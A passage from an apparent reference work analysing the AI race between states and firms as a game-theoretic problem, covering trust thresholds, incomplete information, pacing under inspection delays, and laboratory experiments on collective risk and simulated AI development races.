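Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how much careful work slows a project down. If a state can keep most of its lead while it tests and secures its systems, Roussel's version is the better guide. The other version seems to fit a full halt better. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that their model ends the race when one state builds superintelligence, although the loser might go on to build its own. A careful winner would then have protected nobody unless it could also stop a careless loser.

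Whether a worried state restrains itself alone also depends on how safe it thinks its rival's AI would be. The model assumes that both states run the same 15 percent risk when they race, but a state that thinks its own AI would be safer has an extra reason to win, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The leader with a *C* of 5 restrained alone against a laggard with a *C* of 2. If that leader believes the laggard's racing carries a risk above 17 percent while its own still carries 15, it races. If it puts the laggard's risk above about 31 percent, no *C* is high enough to make it hold back, because it sees its own victory as the best protection. So a government that greatly fears AI may hold back if it considers its rival competent, but race if it considers its rival reckless.

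Different assumptions about the danger also lead to different forecasts of how states would respond to a smaller disaster. Tan expects such "warning shots" to change nothing, since the winner's prize is as large as before. That follows if the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision. In the leader–laggard game, a scare that raised the laggard's *C* from 2 to 3 would turn a mutual race into a stag hunt if the leader's *C* were also 3. If the leader's *C* were 5, the laggard would have been racing alone before the scare, and would then show restraint too.

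### A race in which the leader can slow down

Governments can also slow down, watch their rival and speed up again, like the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Fudenberg and Koh published the paper in September 2026, the same month that leaders of American AI companies called for "pacing the frontier". In the paper's model, *pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

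Fudenberg and Koh separate low, middle and high risk by comparing the *effective hazard* with three rates. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make an all-out race exactly as bad as the rising danger does. The first rate, *g*, is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. The other two describe a firm's profit, which grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises.

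If both firms race when they could both pace, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the effective hazard is below this figure, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium and both firms would rather race together than pace together, which is deadlock in the terms used here. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. When the effective hazard is between the two figures, the firms are in a stag hunt, and when it is above the second, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. In one of the paper's numerical examples, *g* is ½, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

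No region of the model is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up. A firm that cheats gains no head start. It can only replace joint pacing with a joint race, which it does not want to do in the middle region.

Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, and only until the laggard catches up. Whether slowing is worthwhile depends on what the laggard does next. At an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region, a leader facing a rival that never slows gets a payoff of 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. If the laggard would pace after catching up, the leader does better to slow down. In the high region, a leader can gain by slowing even against a rival that races forever, but once the rival catches up, the former leader does better to race too.

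So this very fearful leader uses its lead to work on safety and then rejoins the race, whereas Roussel's leader lets itself be overtaken. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper in which stopping is permanent, have even less reason to slow down alone. With the numbers used in the paper's charts, a firm's future is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms stop now, about 1.2 times if both race forever, and about 0.7 times if it stops beside a rival that never will. A tenfold increase in the hazard lowers the last two values, but racing forever is still worth more than stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. In that case, higher risk prolongs the race because firms that already expect disaster have little left to protect.

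### Hidden progress

The prisoner's dilemma returns when firms can hide what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a rival sees a new system only when its maker deploys it, after a fixed delay. Until then a firm can race in secret, and it keeps the resulting lead even if its rival races in response. Pacing cannot survive any delay in the low region, however short, but it can survive any delay in the high region. In the region between them, if the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than some maximum.

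That maximum depends heavily on how dangerous the firms think the race is. With the rates above and a hazard that stays constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, their formula gives a maximum delay of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. At the lower hazard, both firms still prefer joint pacing to a joint race, but they need to detect cheating about seven times as fast. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on systems before their release.

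### What if the two players see different hazards?

Fudenberg and Koh do not solve the game for players who place the hazard in different regions, but some of their reasoning depends on only one player's estimate, so it still applies.

A state that believes the hazard is in the low region can secure the value of an all-out race by racing, whatever its rival does, and it prefers this to permanent pacing. One such state is therefore enough to rule out lasting joint restraint. If the other state believes the hazard is in the middle region, its best reply to constant racing is to race as well. If it believes the hazard is in the high region, it may slow down when it leads until its rival catches up, but it has no reason to slow down when it is behind, because the rival in front determines the danger.

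Two states that both place the hazard in the middle region can still pace under a mutual threat to race, even if their estimates differ, but inspections must be fast enough to deter the less worried state from cheating. If one state puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, a delay of 0.3 would satisfy the first but tempt the second to cheat. A worried government that designed inspections around its own fears could make them too slow to deter its partner.

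Optimism about safety research, unlike optimism about the hazard, can make a state more willing to cooperate. A state that expects rapid progress on safety gives up less speed by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and a state that puts the effective hazard at 0.3 moves from deadlock into the stag hunt. A government confident that researchers will soon solve the control problem may therefore be a better partner than one that doesn't believe the problem exists.

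The hardest unsolved case arises when capabilities have already outrun safety research. Two equally advanced firms with the same hazard both pause if safety can catch up soon, and keep racing if the wait would be too long. States with different hazards would have different limits on how long they would wait, so in some positions one would want to pause while the other wanted to race. How long a leader should then slow down depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up, and no theorem in the paper covers that choice.

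In these models the players know the hazard from the start and learn nothing from the absence of a disaster. Real governments would learn as they went, and a few years without a disaster could persuade an unworried state that it had been right, even if the danger lay further ahead.

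## A worried state that cannot tell whether its rival is worried

Governments usually have to guess how much danger their rivals see in AI. Game theorists call a player's private information its *type*. In a game of *incomplete information*, players do not know each other's types. Here a state's type is *c*, the loss it expects from catastrophe.

### How much trust a worried state needs

In the example based on the RAND model, State 1 puts *c* at 40 and the racing gain *g* at 16. Suppose State 1 does not know whether State 2 puts *c* at 40 or at 5, while State 2 knows that State 1 is worried. Let *p* be State 1's estimate of the chance that State 2 will restrain. State 1's expected payoff is 60*p* + 4(1 − *p*) if it restrains and 36*p* + 20(1 − *p*) if it races. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, so State 1 restrains only if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that State 2 will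 do the same.

More generally, a worried state gains *c* − *g* by restraining if its rival restrains, and loses *g* by restraining if its rival races. It therefore restrains only if *p*(*c* − *g*) is at least (1 − *p*)*g*, or *p* ≥ *g*/*c*. This ratio is the *trust threshold*, which for State 1 is 16/40, or 0.4. A state that put *c* at 400 would restrain if it saw a 4 percent chance that its rival would too, while one that put *c* at 17 would need a 94 percent chance. So the size of a state's fear matters a great deal when its rival might restrain, but, as Tan found, it cancels out when the rival is certain to race.

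State 1 races if it thinks there is less than a 40 percent chance that State 2 is worried. If State 2 is worried and knows about these doubts, it races too, and each state gets 20 instead of the 60 it could have had.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of international conflict on this kind of doubt in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his theory, states are either benign, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being benign (Yoder and Haynes, *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 2020). A benign state cooperates when this probability is high enough.

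*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives a formula for the threshold in a one-shot version of the game. It sets the value of mutual restraint at 1 and of a mutual race at 0. On that scale, racing alone is worth 0.4 to State 1 and restraining alone is worth −0.4. State 1 can then restrain under the formula if the chance of facing a bad type is at most 0.6, the same threshold as before.

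Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress that peace requires trust on both sides. If State 2 knows that State 1 mistrusts it, whether that mistrust is justified makes no difference.

Kydd's hostile states want to exploit their rivals, whereas an unworried state in an AI race may wish its rival no harm and just think the technology is safe. The threshold is the same in both cases, but a state that is only mistaken about the danger might change its mind if it saw better evidence.

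### When each state doubts the other

Suppose, in an example made up for this reference, that each state's *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each state knows its own *c* but not its rival's, and both know that *g* is 0.3. A state with a *c* below 0.3 races whatever its rival does. A state with a *c* above 0.3, which is 70 percent likely, prefers mutual restraint.

But every state knows that its rival has a 30 percent chance of being a type that always races. The chance of restraint is therefore at most 0.7, so a state needs a *c* of at least 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to risk restraint itself. Types with a *c* between 0.30 and 0.43 race as a precaution. This lowers the chance of restraint to 0.57, and because every state can work this out, types below 0.53 race as well. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a *g* of 0.2.

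| Step | Types that race if *g* = 0.3 | Types that race if *g* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.30 | Below 0.200 |
| 2 | Below 0.43 | Below 0.250 |
| 3 | Below 0.53 | Below 0.267 |
| 4 | Below 0.63 | Below 0.273 |
| 5 | Below 0.81 | Below 0.275 |
| 6 | All | Below 0.276 |

At a *g* of 0.3, even a state with the greatest possible fear ends up racing. It would hold back if it saw just a 30 percent chance that its rival would too, and there is a 70 percent chance that the rival prefers mutual restraint. But a rival with that preference also races if it expects to face a racer.

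At a racing gain *g* of 0.2, the process stops just below 0.28, and restraint can survive among the types above that point. If all types below some cutoff *k* race and all types above it restrain, the chance of meeting a restrained rival is 1 − *k*. A state at the cutoff must be indifferent between racing and restraint, so *k*(1 − *k*) must equal *g*. That product is at most 1/4, when *k* is one half, so if *g* is greater than 1/4, no cutoff works and everyone races.

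Restraint disappears suddenly at this limit. At a *g* of 0.24, the lower of the two possible cutoffs is 0.4, and both states restrain in 36 percent of pairings. At 0.26, they never both restrain, although 74 percent of types still prefer mutual restraint. If the states could see each other's estimates, mutual restraint would be possible in 55 percent of pairings.

As in the RAND model, it is also an equilibrium for every state to race, whatever the value of *g*, so a small *g* makes restraint possible but not certain.

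A state's choice depends heavily on how frightened it thinks its rival could be. Suppose *g* is 16, as in the RAND example, and estimates of *c* are spread evenly from 0 to 100. States with a *c* of 20 or more can then restrain. If the estimates run only from 0 to 50, every state races, even one with a *c* of 50 that would have restrained under the wider range.

The number of unworried types matters less than the number of somewhat worried types just above them, because these are easily scared into racing. If *g* stays at 0.3 and 30 percent of types see no danger, with the rest spread between a *c* of 0.5 and 1, a worried state again faces a 30 percent chance of meeting a racer. It then needs a *c* of at least 0.43 to hold back. All the worried types exceed that, so the unravelling stops at once.

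### A general result about arms races

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) proved that a much smaller doubt can have the same effect. In its model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get zero. A government that builds loses *m*, an amount only that government knows, and gains *a* if its rival does not build. A government that does not build loses *d* if its rival does, and *d* is larger than the highest possible *m*.

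All governments therefore arm if they are sure that their rival will. Those whose cost of arming, *m*, is less than the bonus, *a*, arm whatever they expect their rival to do. Baliga and Sjöström assume that each government's cost is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that both governments know everything else about the game.

*F*(*m*) is the share of types whose cost of arming is at most *m*. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* requires *F*(*m*) × *d* to be at least *m* for every possible cost. If all types with a cost up to *m* arm, a government with cost *m* expects to lose *F*(*m*) × *d* by staying unarmed. Under the condition, this loss is always at least as large as the cost of arming, so the next type has reason to arm as well.

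By the theorem, if the multiplier condition holds, all types arm in the only equilibrium, however small the bonus. If the condition fails, some types can remain unarmed in equilibrium if the bonus is small enough.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *d* is 2 and *a* is 0.01. Only 1 percent of types want to arm whatever happens. Their existence leads others to arm, and the share that arms rises to 3 percent, then to 7, 15, 31, 62 and finally 100.

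An even spread always satisfies the multiplier condition, so it leads to an arms race in this model. In the earlier example, an even spread led to universal racing only when *g* was above 1/4. The results differ because *g* in the RAND payoffs is both the gain from racing alone and the loss from restraining alone, so lowering it reduces both the temptation to race and the fear of being the only one to restrain. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the loss *d* stays large even when the temptation almost vanishes. Their version is closer to the AI race if governments care little about dominating a rival but dread being dominated. In that case, even a very small chance that the rival is unworried could start a race.

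Jervis argued that such spirals occur partly because governments do not understand them, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model they occur even though both governments understand them perfectly.

Baliga and Sjöström note that the contagion cannot occur if everyone knows one side's preferences, so both governments must be in doubt. In the AI example with *g* at 0.3, suppose everyone knows that State B has a *c* of 0.8. State A can then safely match B's restraint if its own *c* is above 0.3. B sees a 70 percent chance of this, well above the 37.5 percent it needs, so it can restrain too. The same reasoning works for any publicly known *c* of at least 0.43.

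A government may find it hard to prove that it is afraid. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that costly signals can reassure a rival under some conditions, and Baliga and Sjöström find that even costless talk can help.

### Why knowing that the rival is worried may not be enough

The economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. Beliefs about another person's beliefs are called *higher-order beliefs*.

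Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows how much such beliefs can matter. It can be adapted to an AI race between two states with a *g* of 16. Everyone knows that State 2 is worried and puts *c* at 25, which gives it a trust threshold of 64 percent. State 1 is equally likely to be unworried or as worried as State 2. If State 1 is worried, its computer automatically sends State 2 a message saying so. State 2's computer confirms receipt, State 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

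If State 2 receives nothing, it is 99 percent sure that State 1 is unworried, and it races. If a worried State 1 receives no confirmation, either its own message or the reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. State 1 therefore sees a slightly less than 50 percent chance that State 2 got the message. That is below its threshold of 64 percent, so it races.

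If State 2 receives the message but no answer to its confirmation, it knows that State 1 is worried. But it is again slightly more likely that the confirmation got lost than that the answer did, and if the confirmation got lost, State 1 is racing for the reason just given. So State 2 races as well. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. Even after twenty messages, when each government knows that the other is worried, knows that the other knows this, and so on through many layers, both still race.

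They lack *common knowledge*, which requires that both know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Restraint becomes possible again if the trust threshold is low enough. At a *c* of 40, a worried state needs only a 40 percent chance that its rival will restrain. A single message can then make restraint possible, because the chance that it got through is nearly even.

In *global games*, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, the players observe the same situation with small errors. Suppose two governments each measure *c* to within 1 point of its true value. State 1's reading is 25, so it knows that State 2's reading is at least 23. But if State 2's reading were 23, it would have to allow that State 1's might be 21. If State 1's reading were 21, it would have to allow that State 2's might be 19, and the same reasoning continues to 17 and then 15. A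 state with a reading of 15 would race whatever its rival did, because 15 is less than *g*, which is 16.

How far the fear spreads depends on the government at the cutoff between racing and restraint. If the errors are small and symmetrical, that government thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be above or below its own, so it sees a 50 percent chance that the rival will hold back. Those odds justify restraint only if *c* is at least twice *g*. When *g* is 16, two governments will race if both put *c* at about 25, even though both prefer mutual restraint and each knows that the other does too. Mutual restraint is possible when *c* is above 32.

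Carlsson and van Damme's theory usually leaves only one equilibrium, but only if some types show restraint whatever their rival does. The RAND payoffs include no such types, so everyone racing is still an equilibrium above 32 too. In Roussel's model, a sufficiently frightened leader shows restraint even when the laggard races, and the existence of such a leader could lead less frightened types to show restraint too, as in Carlsson and van Damme's theory.

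### Doubt about capability can make a race safer

States may also be unsure how advanced their rival is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that this uncertainty sometimes reduces the danger. In their model, two states in a race choose how much progress to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, which may cause a disaster for both states if the winner neglected safety.

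Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. A state that learns it is far ahead can be careful, but two states that learn they are close each cut safety to get in front. The net effect on safety depends on how *decisive* the race is, or how reliably a small lead produces victory.

In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *enmity*, up to a maximum of complete safety. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse a rival's safe victory is than one's own. If enmity is 0.9 and complete safety requires giving up one unit of progress, a leader that is 0.45 units ahead accepts a 50 percent risk of disaster. If its lead is only 0.09, it accepts a 90 percent risk.

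When each state knows only its own capability, a capable state does not know that its rival is right behind it, so it is more careful. Secrecy is therefore safer when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. When luck plays a larger part, states gain less by cutting safety in a close race, so openness is safer. Races are safest when states do not know even their own capability, since they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them.

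Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal without proving its claims, and the US Air Force believed that it had fallen far behind. By the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Their example of the danger of openness is Sputnik, which publicly revealed a small Soviet lead and led the United States to hurry to catch up. Both cases show how information can speed up an arms race, but they are weaker evidence for the model's predictions about safety, because missile counts and launch dates do not measure how careful the engineers were.

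An inspection can therefore help by showing that a rival is worried, but the same inspection may also reveal that the rival is close behind, which can do harm. Fudenberg and Koh favour openness about capability because the firms in their model can respond when a rival speeds up. The states in Emery-Xu's model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to deter cheating.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

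Restraint is easier if the states move one after the other. Suppose that State 1, with its *c* of 40, moves first and State 2 sees its choice. If State 1 races, State 2 will race too, and State 1 gets 20. If State 1 restrains, it gets 60 from a worried rival and 4 from an unworried one. It therefore restrains if it believes there is at least a 29 percent chance that State 2 is worried, compared with 40 percent when the states move together. If State 1 puts the chance above 29 percent, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

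Acemoglu and Wolitzky add the possibility that State 2 mistakes restraint for racing. If State 2 makes this mistake 10 percent of the time and responds to whatever it thinks it saw, State 1 needs 32 percent trust. If State 2 makes it more than about 29 percent of the time, moving first is worse than moving together. Such mistakes may be especially likely with AI laboratories, because a secret project that has slowed down looks much like one that is hiding its progress.

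Repeated choices can help worried states recognize each other, but only if both can see when one has misread the other. In that case, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two well-meaning states eventually learn to cooperate. If a state cannot tell that its rival has misread it, it may take the rival's defensive reaction for aggression, and conflict can become permanent. Kydd concluded from his one-shot model that tragic conflicts between two benign states are probably a small share of all conflicts, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that such conflicts can be common in the repeated game even when mistakes are very rare. Their model is limited because its states care only about the current period, so they never cooperate for the sake of a better future.

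A state's type may also change. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that American promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival could lose credibility when officials leave or change their minds. A state's fear of catastrophe may fade for the same reasons. If State 1 sees a 70 percent chance that State 2's leaders are worried and, if they are, a 50 percent chance that their successors will be too, it sees only a 35 percent chance of lasting restraint, which is below its threshold.

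Baliga and Sjöström assume that types are independent, which is more plausible for arms programmes than for AI. The costs of an arms programme may depend on a leader's taste for prestige or on domestic politics, which can differ from country to country. But two governments assessing the danger of AI study the same technology and can read the same research. A government that finds the evidence frightening therefore has some reason to think that its rival does too.

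A shared assessment can make restraint possible. In the earlier example, where *c* lies between 0 and 1 and *g* is 0.3, the more frightened types can restrain themselves if there is at least a one-in-six chance that both governments rely on the same assessment and so have exactly the same *c*. If the chance is one half, all types with *c* above about 0.37 can do so. Estimates that are close but not identical help less. In the global game, where errors are small but always present, the cutoff at the same *g* is 0.6.

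The unravelling also seems to require a lot of reasoning. It takes six steps when *g* is 0.3 and fourteen when *g* is 0.26. A government that took only the first two steps at 0.3 would race if its *c* was below 0.43. If its rival reasoned this way too, both would show restraint in about a third of pairings. This might not last, because governments that expected 30 percent of their rivals to race, but saw 43 percent do so, would have reason to raise their own cutoffs. A government could also skip the calculation and assume the worst about its rival, as offensive realism expects states to do.

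Yoder and Haynes tested a two-round version of Kydd's model on 321 people, most of them undergraduates. A computer assigned each player to be benign or hostile, and players knew only the chance that the other was benign. The second-round payoffs gave benign players a trust threshold of one half. When the chance that the other player was benign was one third, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even when the first round had offered a moderately costly way to show good intentions.

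Benign pairs also cooperated less than the theory predicted when the chance of meeting a benign player was two thirds, well above the threshold. Perhaps they doubted that other benign players would cooperate. At those odds, cooperating is worthwhile only if benign players cooperate at least three quarters of the time, so a few nervous ones can discourage the rest. Students playing for a dollar a round are poor stand-ins for governments, but their behavior doesn't support the hope that people will restrain themselves because they reason less deeply than the theory assumes.

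### Can an honest disagreement last?

If governments could learn each other's true estimates, they would no longer doubt whether their rival is worried, but they might not be able to keep disagreeing. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior probabilities must have the same estimate of an event if their estimates are common knowledge. Each person's estimate is evidence about what that person has seen, and a rational listener takes it into account.

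Suppose governments A and B both start with a 10 percent probability that a race would end in catastrophe. A runs tests whose results are six times as likely if the danger is real, and its estimate rises to 40 percent. B runs independent tests whose results are three times as likely if the danger is *not* real, and its estimate falls to just under 4 percent. If both put the damage at 100, their values of *c* are 40 and about 4. If *g* is 16, B races and A has to follow.

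If they believe each other's results, both arrive at 18 percent. That puts *c* at 18 for both, just enough for a stag hunt. Sharing evidence could also have the opposite effect. If B's results had been five times as likely in a safe world, the shared estimate would have been about 12 percent, and A would have joined B in a prisoner's dilemma.

Aumann's theorem does not rule out the one-sided races described earlier. It concerns probabilities, so governments could still disagree about how much damage a catastrophe would do. It also requires common knowledge of each side's actual beliefs, and a government that can gain by looking less worried than it is will have trouble convincing anyone that its stated estimate is sincere.

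The theorem also doesn't apply if the governments start from different priors. Suppose A initially gives catastrophe a 50 percent chance and B gives it 1 percent. They then share evidence that is twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. A's estimate rises to 67 percent and B's to 2 percent. B still races, even though neither government has hidden anything or reasoned badly and each can know exactly what the other thinks.

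Such differences may be hard to avoid with AI, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet and states have no past cases to use as a common starting point. More evidence can still narrow the gap. For B to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, the shared evidence would have to be about 19 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

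## Laboratory experiments with an uncertain catastrophe

In theory, two worried governments can both hold back if they trust each other enough. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, because researchers set the danger and the payoffs. Most of the relevant experiments come from climate change research. In them, players pay to prevent a disaster that would hit their whole group. Paying corresponds to restraint in an AI race, and keeping the money to racing.

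### How great must the danger be?

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

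An equal share of the target is €20 per player, which gives these expected earnings:

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 90 percent, the game resembles a stag hunt. A player who expects the others to pay €100 between them does better by adding the last €20 than by paying nothing and probably losing everything. If nobody else pays, one player cannot save the group and does best by keeping the money. At 10 percent, all the players do better if nobody pays, as in deadlock.

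The players responded to the danger roughly as the theory predicts, but half the groups failed even at a 90 percent risk of loss, and they had no chance to discuss their plans. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, let players communicate in a limited way. Before the first and sixth rounds, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, though neither was binding. Players whose group fell short were certain to lose 90 percent of their remaining money, the same average loss as in Milinski's most dangerous version. Nine of the ten groups reached the target. The two experiments used different people many years apart, so talking may not explain the whole improvement, but the result fits Baliga and Sjöström's finding that non-binding talk can help.

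### Uncertain damage and an uncertain threshold

The players in these games knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, but governments do not know how far AI can advance before people lose control of it, or how much safety work would be enough.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment on this kind of uncertainty with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played once in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players announced nonbinding proposals and pledges.

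If the threshold is known to be 150, each player can supply 15 chips for €6 and get €0.75 back. The net cost of €5.25 is small compared with a loss of €15. Uncertainty about the damage makes little difference. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, even the smallest loss would be larger than the cost of preventing it. In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that this kind of uncertainty did not affect cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse.

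Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 160. Once the group's total is in that range, another chip lowers the chance of disaster by one twentieth, which saves its buyer €0.75 on average. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns, so a selfish player won't buy it. Yet it would save the ten players €7.50 between them, so they would all be better off if everyone bought more. The stag hunt has turned back into a prisoner's dilemma. By the same calculation, a selfish player has reason to buy the chip only if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

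Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on both sides of this dividing line, with ten groups for each:

| Threshold | One more chip saves its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
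| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

When the threshold could fall anywhere from 145 to 155, the six groups that did not eliminate the danger still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. When the range was 100 to 200, only one group reduced the danger at all, by 7 percent. The average threshold and the size of the loss were the same throughout, so lower stakes do not explain the failures. Groups failed when each player's contribution made too little difference to the danger.

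Two governments could likewise agree that losing control of AI would be ruinous and still race, because each thought that restraining itself a little more would barely change the odds. The RAND model leaves this out. It applies the whole of *c* as soon as either state accelerates, so both states know exactly where the danger begins. Nobody knows this so precisely for real AI systems, so the wider ranges in the experiment are probably a better guide.

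Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need a way to enforce cooperation, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Their players could exchange promises but could not inspect or punish one another, so their failures are better evidence about informal restraint than about a treaty with penalties. The players were also students with €15 at stake, and governments facing a far larger loss might work harder to reach an agreement.

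### Can better information rescue cooperation?

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a group that starts with a very uncertain threshold can recover when it learns more. They put 240 players from a university in Western Australia into groups of six. In one version of the game, players knew that the threshold was $120. In the other three, they knew at first only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some of these groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

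| What the players knew about the threshold | Average paid by the group | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The smaller improvement in information had no reliable effect. Groups that received the narrowest range paid significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that received no new information. But with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between seven successes and three could be due to chance. Only two of the seven successful groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although that came to just $22 per player.

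Research that locates the danger more precisely could therefore help governments cooperate even after a bad start, but a small gain in precision may not help much. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, so a vague warning about AI may still be better than no warning.

### A race between two companies

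The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, used a race instead of a common account. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited players through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player represented a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

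The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. A winner who had made unsafe choices might then suffer a setback and lose all their points, including those earned along the way. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, at a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

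The table below shows the points players could expect if they had to choose one pace for the whole race. The last column gives the share of unsafe choices that people actually made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
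| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At 10 percent, this simplified game is a deadlock. At both 60 and 90 percent, it is a stag hunt. By the formula for the trust threshold, a player at 60 percent should act safely only if the other player is at least 68 percent likely to do the same, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough. Yet people acted unsafely about equally often in both versions, contrary to the prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance.

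The freedom to change pace is a possible explanation. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. If the maximum risk is 90 percent, that round carries a risk of only 10 percent, and the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. If the maximum is 60 percent, the player can expect about 103. The temptation to cheat slightly is therefore almost the same in both versions, although an all-out race is much more dangerous in the first. A state terrified of an all-out AI race might also be tempted to take a small lead if it thought that would be enough to win.

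Players behaved less safely when the maximum was only 10 percent, but this is weak evidence that they responded to the danger. The researchers added that version later, and its players came from a different mix of countries. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics. Players' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race.

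The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first choice. If the player had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again.

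The risk in the experiment is also private, unlike in the race that worried governments fear. A player's unsafe choices can deprive the rival of points and the prize but cannot cause the rival a setback, and a player who loses the race cannot suffer one. If loss of control threatened everyone, as in the RAND model, a state could not protect itself by coming second. The climate games are closer to the AI race in this respect, since everyone in a group suffers if the group falls short.

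### Language models in the same race

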